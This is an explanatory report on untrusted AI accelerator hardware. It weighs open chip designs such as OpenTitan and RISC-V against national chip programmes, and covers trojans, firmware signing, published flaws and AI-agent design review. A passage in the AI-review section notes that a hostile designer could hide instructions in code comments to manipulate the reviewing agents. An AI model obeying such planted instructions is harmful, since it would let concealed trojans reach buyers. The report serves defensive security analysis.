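# Open hardware and national chip programmes as answers to untrusted AI compute

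## How an AI chip is made and who could tamper with it

Untrusted AI compute is AI hardware whose owner cannot rule out that someone else hid something in it or can still control it. This hardware is mostly accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American firm Nvidia. Few owners designed their accelerators, and almost none manufactured them. A state or laboratory that trains a model on bought chips therefore trusts the designer, the factory and whoever authorises the chips' internal software. One proposed remedy is open hardware, in which designers publish a chip's design so that outsiders can check it. The other is a national chip programme, in which a state brings the design of accelerators, and where it can their manufacture, under its own control.

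*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that a program built from clean source code can still contain malicious code. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into the binary file that the machine runs. Thompson described a Unix compiler that recognised the source of the login command and added a second password known to him. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added another alteration that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations whenever it was compiled. Once he had compiled and installed this version, he could remove both alterations from the source, and the installed compiler would still insert them into every new copy built from it. Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source protects a user from untrusted code. He added that such bugs are harder to find the lower the level of the program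 they are in, and that one in a processor's microcode would be "almost impossible to detect".

A chip also starts as source code, but it goes through more translations than a login program does. Software turns the source into gates and the gates into a drawing, and a factory turns the drawing into silicon, which nobody can read back like a file. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists what users take on trust when they rely on processors with a sealed-off area for secret data. They trust that the design is sound and that the factory followed it. They also trust that nobody copied the chip's secret key during manufacturing or can extract it cheaply afterwards, that computations don't leak data, and that nobody can forge the chip's statements about itself.

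### From instruction set to layout

The instruction set is the list of commands a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching a word from memory. A company or a standards body writes it as a document. RISC-V is an instruction set that anyone may implement without a licence fee. An attacker would gain little by tampering with the document, since it contains no circuits and the programmers who write for the chip read it closely. The lack of circuits also means that a buyer cannot learn from it how a particular chip carries out the commands.

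Engineers then describe the circuits in a hardware description language such as Verilog, producing source code known as the register-transfer level, or RTL. The design firm writes most of the RTL and licenses the rest. *ZTEE*, a study of chip supply chains by the cryptocurrency research organisation Flashbots, reports that memory controllers and clock circuits often come from suppliers such as Cadence, Synopsys or Rambus. Staff at the design firm or its suppliers could add a hardware trojan, a deliberate hidden change to a chip's circuits. *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (Behnam, 2018) divides a trojan into a trigger, which activates under a rare condition, and a payload, which does the harm. Behnam notes that attackers tend to prefer the design stage because they need no access to a factory. The buyer of a closed accelerator never sees the RTL, and ordinary testing seldom activates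 the trigger. If the trigger responds only to one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion random numbers a second will need about 585 years, on average, to hit it.

Synthesis software next turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. One line of RTL might state that an output is off whenever A and B are both on, or C and D are both on; the software can turn that line into a single gate with four inputs. The synthesis tool has the same role as the compiler in Thompson's attack, and Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026) start from that comparison in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* to examine the software used in chip design. A corrupted synthesis tool can insert hidden logic, and a corrupted checking tool, which should confirm that the netlist matches the RTL, can let it pass. They derive 717 possible attacks by combining entry points, mechanisms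 and design stages on paper, and rate 60 of them highly feasible. They also carried out three attacks on a design process built from open-source tools.

Even an inspector who has the netlist may miss a trojan. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) planted trojan-like patterns in netlists as large as those used in industry, with hundreds of thousands to millions of connections. The machine-learning detectors they tried, among the best available, failed to find them.

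More software arranges the gates and wires into the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, usually stored as a GDSII file. Drawing it requires a process design kit (PDK) from the foundry, the factory that makes chips from other firms' layouts. The kit contains the rules and ready-made cells for one manufacturing process. Foundries usually share it only under a non-disclosure agreement, and Flashbots points out that the agreement also covers layouts drawn with the kit. Designers therefore normally have no right to publish the layout of an advanced chip. Around this stage, engineers also add test circuits, including chains that let a tester read out the chip's internal state. According to Hashmat and colleagues, a compromised tool could leave behind a concealed debugging port.

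### From masks to the data centre

The layout is turned into masks, the plates through which the foundry prints each layer onto a silicon wafer. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea as foundries it uses. Once the layout goes to a foundry, the designer also has to trust others. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, consider who could alter the chip at this hand-off: an interceptor of the files, a rogue process engineer, or the foundry as a whole. A wholly malicious foundry could do almost anything, even change the doping of individual transistors (the impurities that set their electrical behaviour). The attack the paper studies needs only one person with access to the files, who swaps a standard cell for another from the same library. The rest of the factory then prints the altered chip without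 knowing. A buyer could look for the swap, but inspection at a fine enough resolution normally means milling or etching the chip away under an electron microscope, so the buyer can't use the chips that are inspected.

An accelerator contains more than one piece of silicon. Nvidia buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, joins the memory stacks and processor in one unit using a packaging technology called CoWoS, and hires contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet to assemble and test the product. Any of these firms could in principle substitute a part, and the buyer sees only a sealed package. The memory is a sensitive part. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which examines the security of Nvidia's H100 accelerator, notes that data must be unencrypted in the GPU's own memory while the GPU works on it, even in the mode that encrypts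 everything on the way there. That data includes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Each chip also needs its own identity. A common method is key injection, in which somebody generates a secret number outside the chip and burns it into tiny fuses on the chip. Whoever generates the number can keep a copy and use it to pass off an ordinary computer as a protected chip. The buyer could not detect the copying even with a perfect microscope, because it changes nothing in the silicon. Circuits that generate the key inside the chip, from electrical noise or small manufacturing irregularities, reduce this risk if the foundry built them as designed. Bellemare therefore distinguishes a curious manufacturer, who may try to read the key but builds the chip correctly, from a malicious one, who may also alter the chip, and designs for the malicious one.

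Flashbots puts the number of parties that may handle a chip during packaging, testing and similar steps at up to ten. Each firm controls only its own part of the process, and none sees all of it. A government can also be involved. A licence that the United States granted in February 2026 required Nvidia's H200 accelerators to be inspected on American soil before shipment to Chinese customers, according to the company's annual report. Chips can also be tampered with during repairs years later. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), which deals with simpler chips, identifies programming, refurbishment and repair as the stages where tampering with internal software is most likely, because technicians legitimately reprogram parts there and an extra change goes unnoticed.

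### Firmware, signatures and boot

Firmware is the software that runs on a chip's own control processors, below the operating system. The vendor writes it and can issue new versions long after delivery, so an accelerator's behaviour can change while its circuits stay the same. Chips use two cryptographic tools to guard against false firmware.

A hash is a short number of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file. If one letter of the file changes, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A digital signature relies on a pair of matching numbers. The vendor keeps one, the signing key, secret and stores the other, or its hash, in every chip. To authorise new firmware, the vendor combines the firmware's hash with the signing key to produce a signature. The chip can then use the other number to confirm that the signature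 belongs to exactly this file and was made with the signing key.

Suppose a vendor signs version 2 of its firmware, whose hash begins 7c1e. An intruder in a warehouse alters the file so that it copies data to a hidden place. The altered file's hash begins e940, so the vendor's signature no longer matches. A chip with secure boot checks signatures before running any firmware and rejects the file. A chip with only measured boot runs it, but first stores the new hash in a protected record, where a customer who checks can see that it is wrong. If the intruder installs version 1, an old release with a known flaw, its signature is genuine, so secure boot lets it run unless the chip also blocks outdated versions. With measured boot, a customer who compares hashes can still detect the change. If the vendor itself signs a version 3 that copies data, neither check reveals the problem, because the signature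 is valid and the recorded hash is on the vendor's list of approved versions.

Both methods depend on a root of trust, the small circuit that starts first, checks the next piece of code and holds the device's identity. *Ascend-CC* (2024), a proposal for protecting models on accelerators like Huawei's Ascend, uses secure boot, in which the control processor checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware so that an attacker cannot load an unsigned image. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes a measured boot for chips from Graphcore, a British firm. The chip derives its working keys partly from the firmware's hash, so altered firmware gets different keys and cannot unlock what the previous version protected.

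Gu and colleagues pieced together the sequence on the H100. Code fixed inside the GPU checks its first firmware, as does a separate Microchip security controller on boards that have one. Each control processor then has to pass a check before it starts. The next step is attestation, in which a device signs a statement of which firmware it has loaded. The chip derives a key from a secret in its fuses and measurements of the firmware, then uses that key to sign a report of 64 records, each containing the hash of one component. The customer's software traces the signature through a chain of five certificates to Nvidia's root certificate, checks with an Nvidia server whether any of them has been withdrawn, and compares the hashes with reference values that also come from Nvidia. A passing report establishes that a chip Nvidia recognises is running firmware Nvidia approves. *Benchmarking Confidential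 Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also defines attestation for the next generation as a signed measurement that leads back to the manufacturer's root of trust.

Nobody can check a finished chip's circuits against the design by reducing them to a number, as a hash does for firmware.

### Four things called "open"

Vendors and engineers use "open" to describe four separate layers of a chip, and opening one does not open the others.

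| What is open | What outsiders can examine | What stays hidden | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | The commands and what each must do | The circuits that carry them out | RISC-V |
| RTL | The logic as the designers wrote it, including any trojan written there | Licensed blocks, the layout, and whether the factory built this logic | OpenTitan, a design for a root-of-trust chip |
| Layout with process design kit | The drawing that went to the foundry, and how it follows from the RTL | Whether the foundry kept to it, and who has copies of the keys | Designs for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process |
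| Firmware or driver source | The control software as its authors wrote it | The circuits below, the signing key, and whether the installed binary came from this source | Nvidia's kernel driver modules |

An open design, in the usual sense, is a chip whose RTL is public, though its layout and process design kit may still be secret. OpenTitan is one example. Flashbots explains that such projects keep the layout closed so that they can use a modern manufacturing process. At the time of that study, the most advanced process with a public kit was SkyWater's at 130 nanometres, while the leading foundries had reached about 2. (These figures are more names for generations of technology than measurements.) Flashbots estimates that making the same chip at 130 instead of 28 nanometres can cost twenty times as much and make it five to ten times worse in speed or power. That may be tolerable for a small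 security chip, but an accelerator built that way could not compete.

The H100 is at least partly open in two of the four senses. Its control processors use the RISC-V instruction set, and Nvidia publishes the source code of its kernel driver and of the tool that checks attestation reports. Gu and colleagues still had to intercept traffic between the chip and its driver and read patents to work out how the chip protects data, and some of the internal hand-offs remained unclear to them.

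### Hidden function, remote shut-off and denial of supply

A buyer of accelerators may fear three different things. One is a hidden function, where the chip does something besides its declared work, such as leaking a key or sending out a model's weights. The cause can be a trojan in the circuits or a few lines of firmware. In the summer of 2025, a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its AI chips. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported that the company's chief security officer replied that there were none. Because the RTL and firmware are closed, outsiders have little means of testing either claim. Open designs are supposed to make such testing possible.

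Remote shut-off lets someone else disable chips the owner already has. The switch may be a hidden function or a publicly known legal requirement. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* acknowledges that some commentators and policymakers want such controls, opposes them, and states that the company's GPUs have none. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress in November 2026, would go less far, requiring a way to verify an advanced chip's location, possibly by having the GPU answer a signal. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia staff had told him privately they could do this. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Checking a chip's location does not disable it, but such a signal would open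 a channel between the chip and an outside party, which a remote shut-off would also need. A vendor has some leverage even without a special circuit. If Nvidia withdrew an H100's certificates, customers' attestation checks would fail, although the chip could still compute for anyone willing to skip those checks.

Denial of supply, where the chips never arrive, involves no tampering. Of the three fears, it is the one that already shows up in the seller's accounts. The United States began restricting exports of advanced accelerators to China in 2022. When it extended the licence requirement to Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Washington later allowed some sales of the stronger H200, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Three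 weeks later its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the shipments had stopped and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing had also been holding back imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting its approval. Renting may not get around a ban on buying, because the United States also moved that month to keep Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres abroad, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported. A published design helps such a buyer only if a foundry is able and allowed to build it.

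## The case for open chip designs

The argument for open chips relies heavily on OpenTitan, a root-of-trust design whose RTL anyone can download, study and build. Google launched the project in 2018 with partners including lowRISC, a not-for-profit company in Cambridge, England, which hosts it. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German institute for applied security research, tests the chips in its laboratory. Between them, these organisations argue that a published design attracts more reviewers, that it can outlast the vendor that first sold it, and that buyers can verify the seller's claims about it. They all have a stake in OpenTitan, but their arguments are specific enough to compare with what reviewers have found.

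Google came to favour open designs through its experience as a buyer. According to its *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), in 2009 the company began shipping devices with roots of trust bought from vendors. The vendors designed the hardware and software themselves and gave customers little or no access to the source, so Google could not fully establish how secure its own products were. By 2014 it had decided that it needed its own chip. Google argues that making the design open rather than secret saves money because companies can pool their work on a common part. Its *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) adds that customers can buy the chip from a supplier or have it manufactured, so they can use several suppliers or control production from end to end.

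lowRISC (2026) attributes much of the benefit of open designs to shared maintenance, academic interest and "retention of expertise regardless of employer". An engineer who works on OpenTitan can continue after changing jobs, which is not possible with a company's closed designs. The University of Cambridge, where lowRISC began in 2014, describes the company as a neutral home that maintains open designs for the long term.

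In Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, the institute's director, Georg Sigl, calls open hardware vital for technological sovereignty. But the same announcement warns that hardware needs specialised physical tests as well as code inspection. lowRISC's chief executive, Javier Orensanz Martinez, agrees in the announcement that transparency reaches its full potential only when combined with "ruthless, independent testing".

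The claim that an open design can outlast its vendor has partial support so far. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chipmaker, produces the first OpenTitan part, Earl Grey. According to OpenTitan's own history, another firm, Rivos, announced a working root of trust based on a second version, Darjeeling, in October 2025. In August 2026, lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026) announced a smaller version for wearable devices. Other companies can evidently reuse the code, but moving Earl Grey itself from Nuvoton to another factory would be harder, because a layout drawn with one foundry's process design kit does not fit another's.

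### What RISC-V opens

Earl Grey's processor uses the RISC-V instruction set. The standard has a compulsory core of basic commands and optional extensions, such as one for vectors, in which a single command works on a whole row of numbers. It also defines three levels of privilege, the lowest for ordinary programs, the middle one for the operating system, and the highest for the firmware that controls the whole machine. Vendors may add their own commands, but Michely (2024) reports in *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU* that no central registry exists for these additions, so two vendors can give the same binary code to different commands.

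The RISC-V standard doesn't require vendors to publish their circuits, and most don't. In *RISCover*, Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues (2025) tested eight RISC-V processors from three vendors, which they describe as all the models then on sale that could run a 64-bit Linux system. RTL was available for only two of them, the C906 and C910 from T-Head, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. The closed ones included the faster models from the American firm SiFive and newer ones from T-Head itself. *Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors* (2025) notes that the variety of implementations also leads to vulnerabilities specific to one processor. It therefore presents a set of tests that can be run on each chip to detect whether memory access times reveal secret data.

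The shared standard is somewhat useful for security even when the circuits are closed. If eight processors are supposed to follow it and one gives a different answer from the other seven, a tester has good reason to examine that one.

### How OpenTitan starts up

Earl Grey is a separate small chip that sits beside the main processor of a laptop or server. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, describe how it starts:

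1. The chip runs its ROM, a program that the factory builds into the silicon and that nobody can change afterwards. The ROM checks the signature on the next program, ROM_EXT, using public keys in a memory that can be written only once. These keys belong to the "Silicon Creator", the organisation responsible for the chip as delivered.
2. ROM_EXT, which can be updated, checks the signature on the owner's firmware. Before handing over control, it restricts that firmware's access to the most sensitive parts of the chip.
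3. The owner's firmware does the chip's everyday work. It can also leave requests for ROM_EXT to carry out, such as raising the oldest firmware version that the chip will accept.

Like the Graphcore chips, roots of trust of this kind tie their keys to the hash of the firmware. The chip combines a secret number unique to the device with the hash of the next program to produce a new secret. The following stage can do the same with the program after that, so changing an early program changes every later key, including those that sign attestation reports. Outsiders can read how an open design derives these keys, but each chip's initial secret must stay hidden.

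A life-cycle controller records which stage of its life the chip has reached. The production state disables the debugging functions that engineers used during development. A state for returned chips re-enables them so the manufacturer can find out what went wrong. An attacker who could force a working chip into this state might read its secrets, so the controller is one of the most security-critical circuits in the design.

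Ownership transfer is most relevant to a buyer who distrusts the seller. Some vendors use co-signing, in which the chip won't run the customer's firmware unless the vendor has signed it too, so the vendor can delay or refuse an update. On Earl Grey, the current owner's firmware can ask ROM_EXT to change the device's owner, after which the chip accepts the new owner's firmware. Google presents this as a way to avoid co-signing and give owners full control of their update schedule. But the ROM still checks ROM_EXT against the Silicon Creator's keys, so a new owner takes over only the third program in the sequence and not ROM_EXT, which is the second.

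Signatures are little help if an attacker can make the chip skip the signature check. In a fault attack, someone with physical access disturbs the chip at a chosen moment with a laser, an electromagnetic pulse or a dip in its supply voltage, trying to flip a bit or change the result of a check. OpenTitan uses redundancy to defend against this. Ordinary software stores "true" and "false" as 1 and 0, which differ in one bit. ROM_EXT instead uses the hexadecimal numbers 739 and 1d4. In binary these are 11100111001 and 00111010100, which differ in eight of their eleven places, so flipping one bit of either produces a number that means neither "true" nor "false". The code also repeats some comparisons immediately. In hardware, the processor can run in lockstep, which means that duplicate logic does the same work and any mismatch raises an alarm.

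### Tests before and after manufacture

Synthesis software may silently remove such redundancy, because it tries to make circuits small and the duplicate never changes the result in normal operation. The RTL then contains a defence that the netlist lacks. *SYNFI* (Nasahl, Osorio et al., 2022) describes a tool built to find this kind of loss in OpenTitan before manufacture.

SYNFI makes two copies of a piece of the netlist. In one copy it imitates a fault by giving a gate the wrong function, for instance by inverting its output. It then turns both copies into a logical formula and runs a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. If the solver finds a solution, the fault can change the output without setting off an alarm. If there is no solution, the researchers have proved that the fault cannot do this, but only for that piece of circuit, the states they specified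 and the number of simultaneous faults they allowed.

They applied the tool to the block that performs AES, a standard cipher that scrambles data in a fixed number of rounds. An attacker who can alter the round counter may end the process early and get weakly encrypted output. The counter was originally unprotected, and 10 of 18 possible single faults changed its value. Setting it to a particular value took two faults at once, and 8 of 302 combinations worked. The team then redesigned the counter with three copies of its control logic. The new version counts completed rounds up and remaining rounds down, and the two numbers must add up to the total. In a ten-round encryption, they might be 3 and 7. If a fault changes the 3 to a 9, the sum becomes 16 and the chip raises an alarm.

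When the researchers repeated the analysis on the new circuit, no single fault got through, but about 0.13 per cent of some 34,700 double faults did. The protection increased the circuit's size from about 20 to 156 gate equivalents, a standard measure. The proof covered only the counter's step from 1 to 2, which the researchers considered enough to show that the synthesis software had left the redundancy in place. They also confirmed that a fault could not move the life-cycle controller unnoticed from production to the state for returned chips, and that lockstep catches a fault in the processor's record of which instruction comes next.

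This is good evidence that the design improved, but weaker evidence that openness was the reason. Most of the researchers worked for Google or lowRISC, and the team used the project's internal design process with a proprietary cell library, as a closed company could have done. Publication does let others examine the result, because the tool and the fixes are public and the team also ran the analysis on a netlist made with open-source software, which outsiders can reproduce. Nasahl and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also study an open design for weaknesses.

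The project froze the RTL of Earl Grey in June 2023 and sent the design for manufacture that November. Production at Nuvoton began in February 2025, and in March 2026 Google announced that OpenTitan was shipping in Chromebooks. By then more than 275 people had contributed code, up from 176 a year earlier. Google reports that over 40,000 tests run every night and that both code and functional coverage exceed 90 per cent. Code coverage is the share of the RTL that the tests exercise, and functional coverage is the share of situations on a prepared list that the tests reach. Both measure how thoroughly engineers have tested the design, but a covered line can still contain a mistake that no test was designed to detect.

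Google also calls the chip the first commercially available open root of trust whose secure boot supports SLH-DSA, a signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. Manufacturers have to build in this support from the start, because they can't add it to the ROM of a chip already in use. A second generation, now in development, will add newer methods for boot and attestation.

Data centres matter more than laptops for AI, and the schedule for putting the chip in them has slipped. In February 2025 Google expected Chromebooks with the chip later that year and data-centre use shortly afterwards. The Chromebooks came in March 2026, when Google said it was working to deploy the chip in its data centres and expected to finish later that year. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of an announcement that the deployment was complete. A page of Google's cloud documentation lists OpenTitan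 among the open projects the company contributes to and uses, next to its "Titan chips", but gives no date or number for servers containing Earl Grey.

Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes attacks on both early engineering samples and production chips. The tests assumed a highly capable attacker with the chip in hand. Laboratory staff exposed the silicon by etching and precision milling, then used the faint light that working transistors emit to locate the sensitive circuits. They measured side channels, such as signals that leak while the chip handles a key, and fired lasers at the circuits to cause faults. They used these methods against the memory, the Ibex processor core and the cryptographic units. The laboratory site is certified at the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation,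 but that certificate is not a rating of OpenTitan.

According to Fraunhofer AISEC, the work led to "several hardening measures and tooling improvements" that benefit later production runs and deployments. The institute doesn't list or count the weaknesses it found, so a prospective buyer cannot tell how serious they were or which of them remain in chips already sold. However, the partners have published the catalogue of tests. A state with a suitable laboratory could buy some chips and repeat the tests, using the RTL to work out where to aim. With a closed chip, it would have to find the sensitive circuits first and would depend on the vendor for any explanation.

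### GhostWrite and the unread source

T-Head's C910 is a harder test of the claim that openness exposes flaws, because T-Head had published the core's RTL. CNX Software (2021) reported that T-Head had released four cores, including the C906 and C910, under a licence that lets anyone use the code. In 2024, researchers at CISPA, a German information security centre, disclosed a flaw in the C910 that they named GhostWrite.

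A program normally reaches memory through virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses after checking that the program has permission. On the C910, certain malformed vector instructions skip the translation and write a byte to whatever physical address the program supplies. Any program can therefore overwrite the operating system. Thomas and colleagues changed the routine that reports which user is running a program so that it always returned 0, the administrator's number. The attack took less than a second and worked every time on three different boards. A variation also let them read all of the memory. They demonstrated the flaw on machines rented from Scaleway, a French cloud provider, as well.

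They found the flaw by testing the processors, not by reading RTL. Their tool, RISCover, sends short random sequences of instructions to different processors and compares the results, a technique known as differential fuzzing. Given one of the malformed instructions, the C906 reported a memory error, while the C910 continued without reporting one. The difference appeared within the first second of testing. FOSDEM's *How Secure Are Commercial RISC-V CPUs?*, the summary of a conference talk on this work, adds that manual analysis had missed the flaw.

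No one could have found GhostWrite by reading the published RTL for the C910, because T-Head had left out the vector unit, which contained the flaw. According to a discussion in the code repository, the company left it out because the vector standard was not yet final. The researchers ran Cascade, a leading RTL fuzzer, on the published C906 and C910 for 14 days without finding GhostWrite. The flaw is therefore weak evidence about how well public review works. It does show that an "open-source processor" can contain closed circuits, and that a buyer would have to check which circuits are closed.

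The C906 is a fairer test, and the result is worse for openness. RISCover took less than two minutes on the finished chip to find a sequence of three instructions that freezes the processor until someone restarts it. Here the flaw was in the published RTL, and it had been there for over two years when the researchers reported it to T-Head. Cascade missed this flaw too, because it did not generate T-Head's additional instructions. Thomas and colleagues think that RTL fuzzers could have detected it if someone had added those instructions.

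Some published source is also hard to read. In Chips and Cheese's *Alibaba/T-HEAD’s Xuantie C910*, a software engineer who tried to understand the C910 from its code found the work "time consuming and painful" and suspected that a program had generated parts of it from source that T-Head had not released. Simulation is also slow. Thomas and colleagues could test about 18,000 to 59,000 instructions a second on real chips, while Cascade reached 110 a second on a simulated C906 and 26 on a simulated C910.

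Once the C906 flaw was known, the researchers used the published RTL to reproduce the freeze in a simulation with a six-instruction program, which confirmed that the mistake was in the RTL. This check isn't possible with a closed chip. But publication changed little for the chips' owners. The C906 flaw has no remedy, and the only remedy for GhostWrite is to switch off the vector unit, which can slow memory copying by up to a third. Intel and AMD can often correct a faulty processor by updating its microcode, the internal instructions that control it, but these RISC-V chips have no equivalent.

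Other work is more favourable to openness. *GoldenFuzz* (2025) reports five previously unknown vulnerabilities in open cores, including two in the widely used CVA6, which mishandled settings for the order in which it reads the bytes of a number. It also reports two vulnerabilities in a commercial core. *Synthesizing Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts for RISC-V Open-Source Processors* (2024) found undocumented ways that CVA6 and Ibex, the core in OpenTitan, can leak data. These findings do not show whether open cores are more or less secure than closed ones, because researchers test the cores they can access. *WhisperFuzz* (2024) explains that its team chose open processors because most commercial ones have no available source.

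### AI models as reviewers

The C906 suggests that open chip designs lacked close review. Few people can read RTL well, and OpenTitan alone had about 500,000 lines of hardware code in early 2025. AI models could make such review much easier to obtain.

MacDonald and colleagues tested this with Mjolnir, a system of AI agents that reviews the code of open roots of trust. One agent first surveys the project and summarises what each part trusts and which unusual code is deliberate. Without this summary, a model may report OpenTitan's deliberately repeated comparisons as clumsy code, or overlook a place where one is missing. Other agents then search the files in parallel, one file each. A sceptical reviewer agent tries to refute every finding. For each finding that survives, another agent writes a test that runs in the project's own simulator and triggers the flaw. The test may not alter the code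 being reviewed, and the reviewer checks that it demonstrates a real flaw.

The team scanned two parts of OpenTitan once each with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a low-priced model from Google:

| Part of OpenTitan | Lines of code | Flaws reported | Confirmed by maintainers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROM_EXT firmware | 1,300 | 3 | 3 | $47 |
| Top level of the Earl Grey RTL | 23,500 | 5 | 5 | $146 |

All eight flaws were previously unknown. The RTL flaws are especially significant because they were found in a design that already had thousands of nightly tests and coverage above 90 per cent. It is unclear how serious the eight are, because MacDonald and colleagues are withholding the details until the projects have fixed them, and because their definition of a security-relevant flaw includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some additional ability, such as physical access.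 Experts can disagree about such cases. Maintainers of Caliptra, a related open design, agreed only about half the time when they judged the same findings separately.

A clean scan would not prove much either. The team also collected 34 known flaws in Caliptra's firmware, all corrected after the models' training data ended. Mjolnir found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, while simpler single-agent reviews found at most 7 and 12. With Flash, Mjolnir's search found 8 flaws that its reviewer then wrongly rejected. Results also varied between scans. In five runs over Caliptra's runtime firmware, 16 of the 25 distinct issues appeared only once. Someone who wants more confidence can easily run the system again at these prices, preferably with several models.

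This makes publication more valuable to buyers, who no longer have to rely on volunteers to have read the right file. A government ministry or AI laboratory can scan an open design for the price of a hotel room, repeat the scan when better models appear, and share working tests with other buyers. A closed vendor can, and probably should, run the same agents on its own RTL, but its customers have to take its word for the result.

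Attackers can do the same. Mjolnir's code is public, and its creators argue that the benefit to defenders outweighs the risk because general-purpose models already help attackers. That seems reasonable for firmware, because the owner can install a fix. But defenders have to find flaws in RTL and ROM before manufacture, because every chip already made will keep them. Attackers can search for flaws throughout the chip's working life, using each new generation of models. Earl Grey's RTL dates from 2023, so people will examine it with models far stronger than any its designers had. Designers therefore have reason to publish early and scan heavily before sending a design to the factory. The maintainers of three code repositories for open roots of trust have begun to work this way, and Mjolnir reviewed more than 800 proposed changes for them over four months.

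AI review also gives a buyer better grounds for trusting a designer's competence than for trusting the designer's intentions. Mjolnir assumes that the code does not try to manipulate the agents reading it, but a hostile designer could do that, for example by hiding instructions in comments. The flaws Mjolnir found were, as far as anyone has said, honest errors, whereas someone planting a trojan would take care to make the code look ordinary. MacDonald and colleagues mention a study in which language models caught flaws planted in competition chips, but the models did this by comparing versions of the code, without reasoning about security. A buyer of a new design has no clean version to compare it with.

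Even a perfect review of the RTL would not show that the finished chip matches it. Someone with access to the design files before they reach the foundry could swap one standard cell for another, as in the attack that Dorschel and colleagues studied. OpenTitan's nightly tests would still pass, and Mjolnir would report the same eight flaws, because both work from the source code. SYNFI would also miss the swap, because it works from a netlist made earlier. Fraunhofer's staff used lasers to test how well the circuits in finished chips resist attack, but their account describes no attempt to check that those circuits matched the published design.

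## The case for national chips

Publishing a design lets outsiders read it but gives them no power over the companies that turn it into a chip. A government has that power over companies on its own territory. It can order a designer to hand over its RTL, send inspectors into a factory and vet the employees who hold the signing keys. Governments that want their own accelerators argue that they can do none of this to a foreign supplier, while the supplier's home state can. They also fear that the supplier will stop delivering.

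DARE (Digital Autonomy with RISC-V in Europe) is a European project to design a processor and two accelerators for supercomputers. Its launch announcement, *Europe Takes a Major Step Towards Digital Autonomy in HPC and AI* (2025), calls Europe's reliance on outside hardware and software a risk to security, economic stability and competitiveness. The stated aim is for Europe to have "full control over its critical computing infrastructure". The announcement names no attacker and describes no attack, so the project is as much industrial policy as precaution. The Irish Times' *German and Dutch strategic innovation agencies to collaborate on AI chip design* (2026) describes that collaboration as part of a European effort to depend less on both the United States and China.

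American politicians have supplied much of the evidence that a state can pressure its chip companies. On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the smuggling of its chips into China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the chairman, Tim Scott, telling him that where a company's technology affects national security, "Allegiance to this country is not negotiable." IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia had announced earlier that week that it would make certain overseas cloud providers verify where its chips were. Foreign customers can therefore see that their supplier is under political pressure, whether or not there is a secret order.

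American rules also reach companies outside the United States. According to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Taiwan's TSMC suspended some Chinese designers' orders for advanced chips after new US rules closed a route that had let some designers avoid individual export licences. TSMC was generally steering them towards its much older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. The designers owned their designs but could not get those chips made there because of a third country's law.

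### The H20 dispute

China's government acted on the argument about compulsion in the summer of 2025. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market, weak enough to comply with US export limits. The US government blocked sales of the chip in April, then lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia.

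The regulator's statement, quoted by TRT World, gave two grounds for concern about "backdoor security risks": US lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking functions, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) took this to mean that the functions were built into the H20. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

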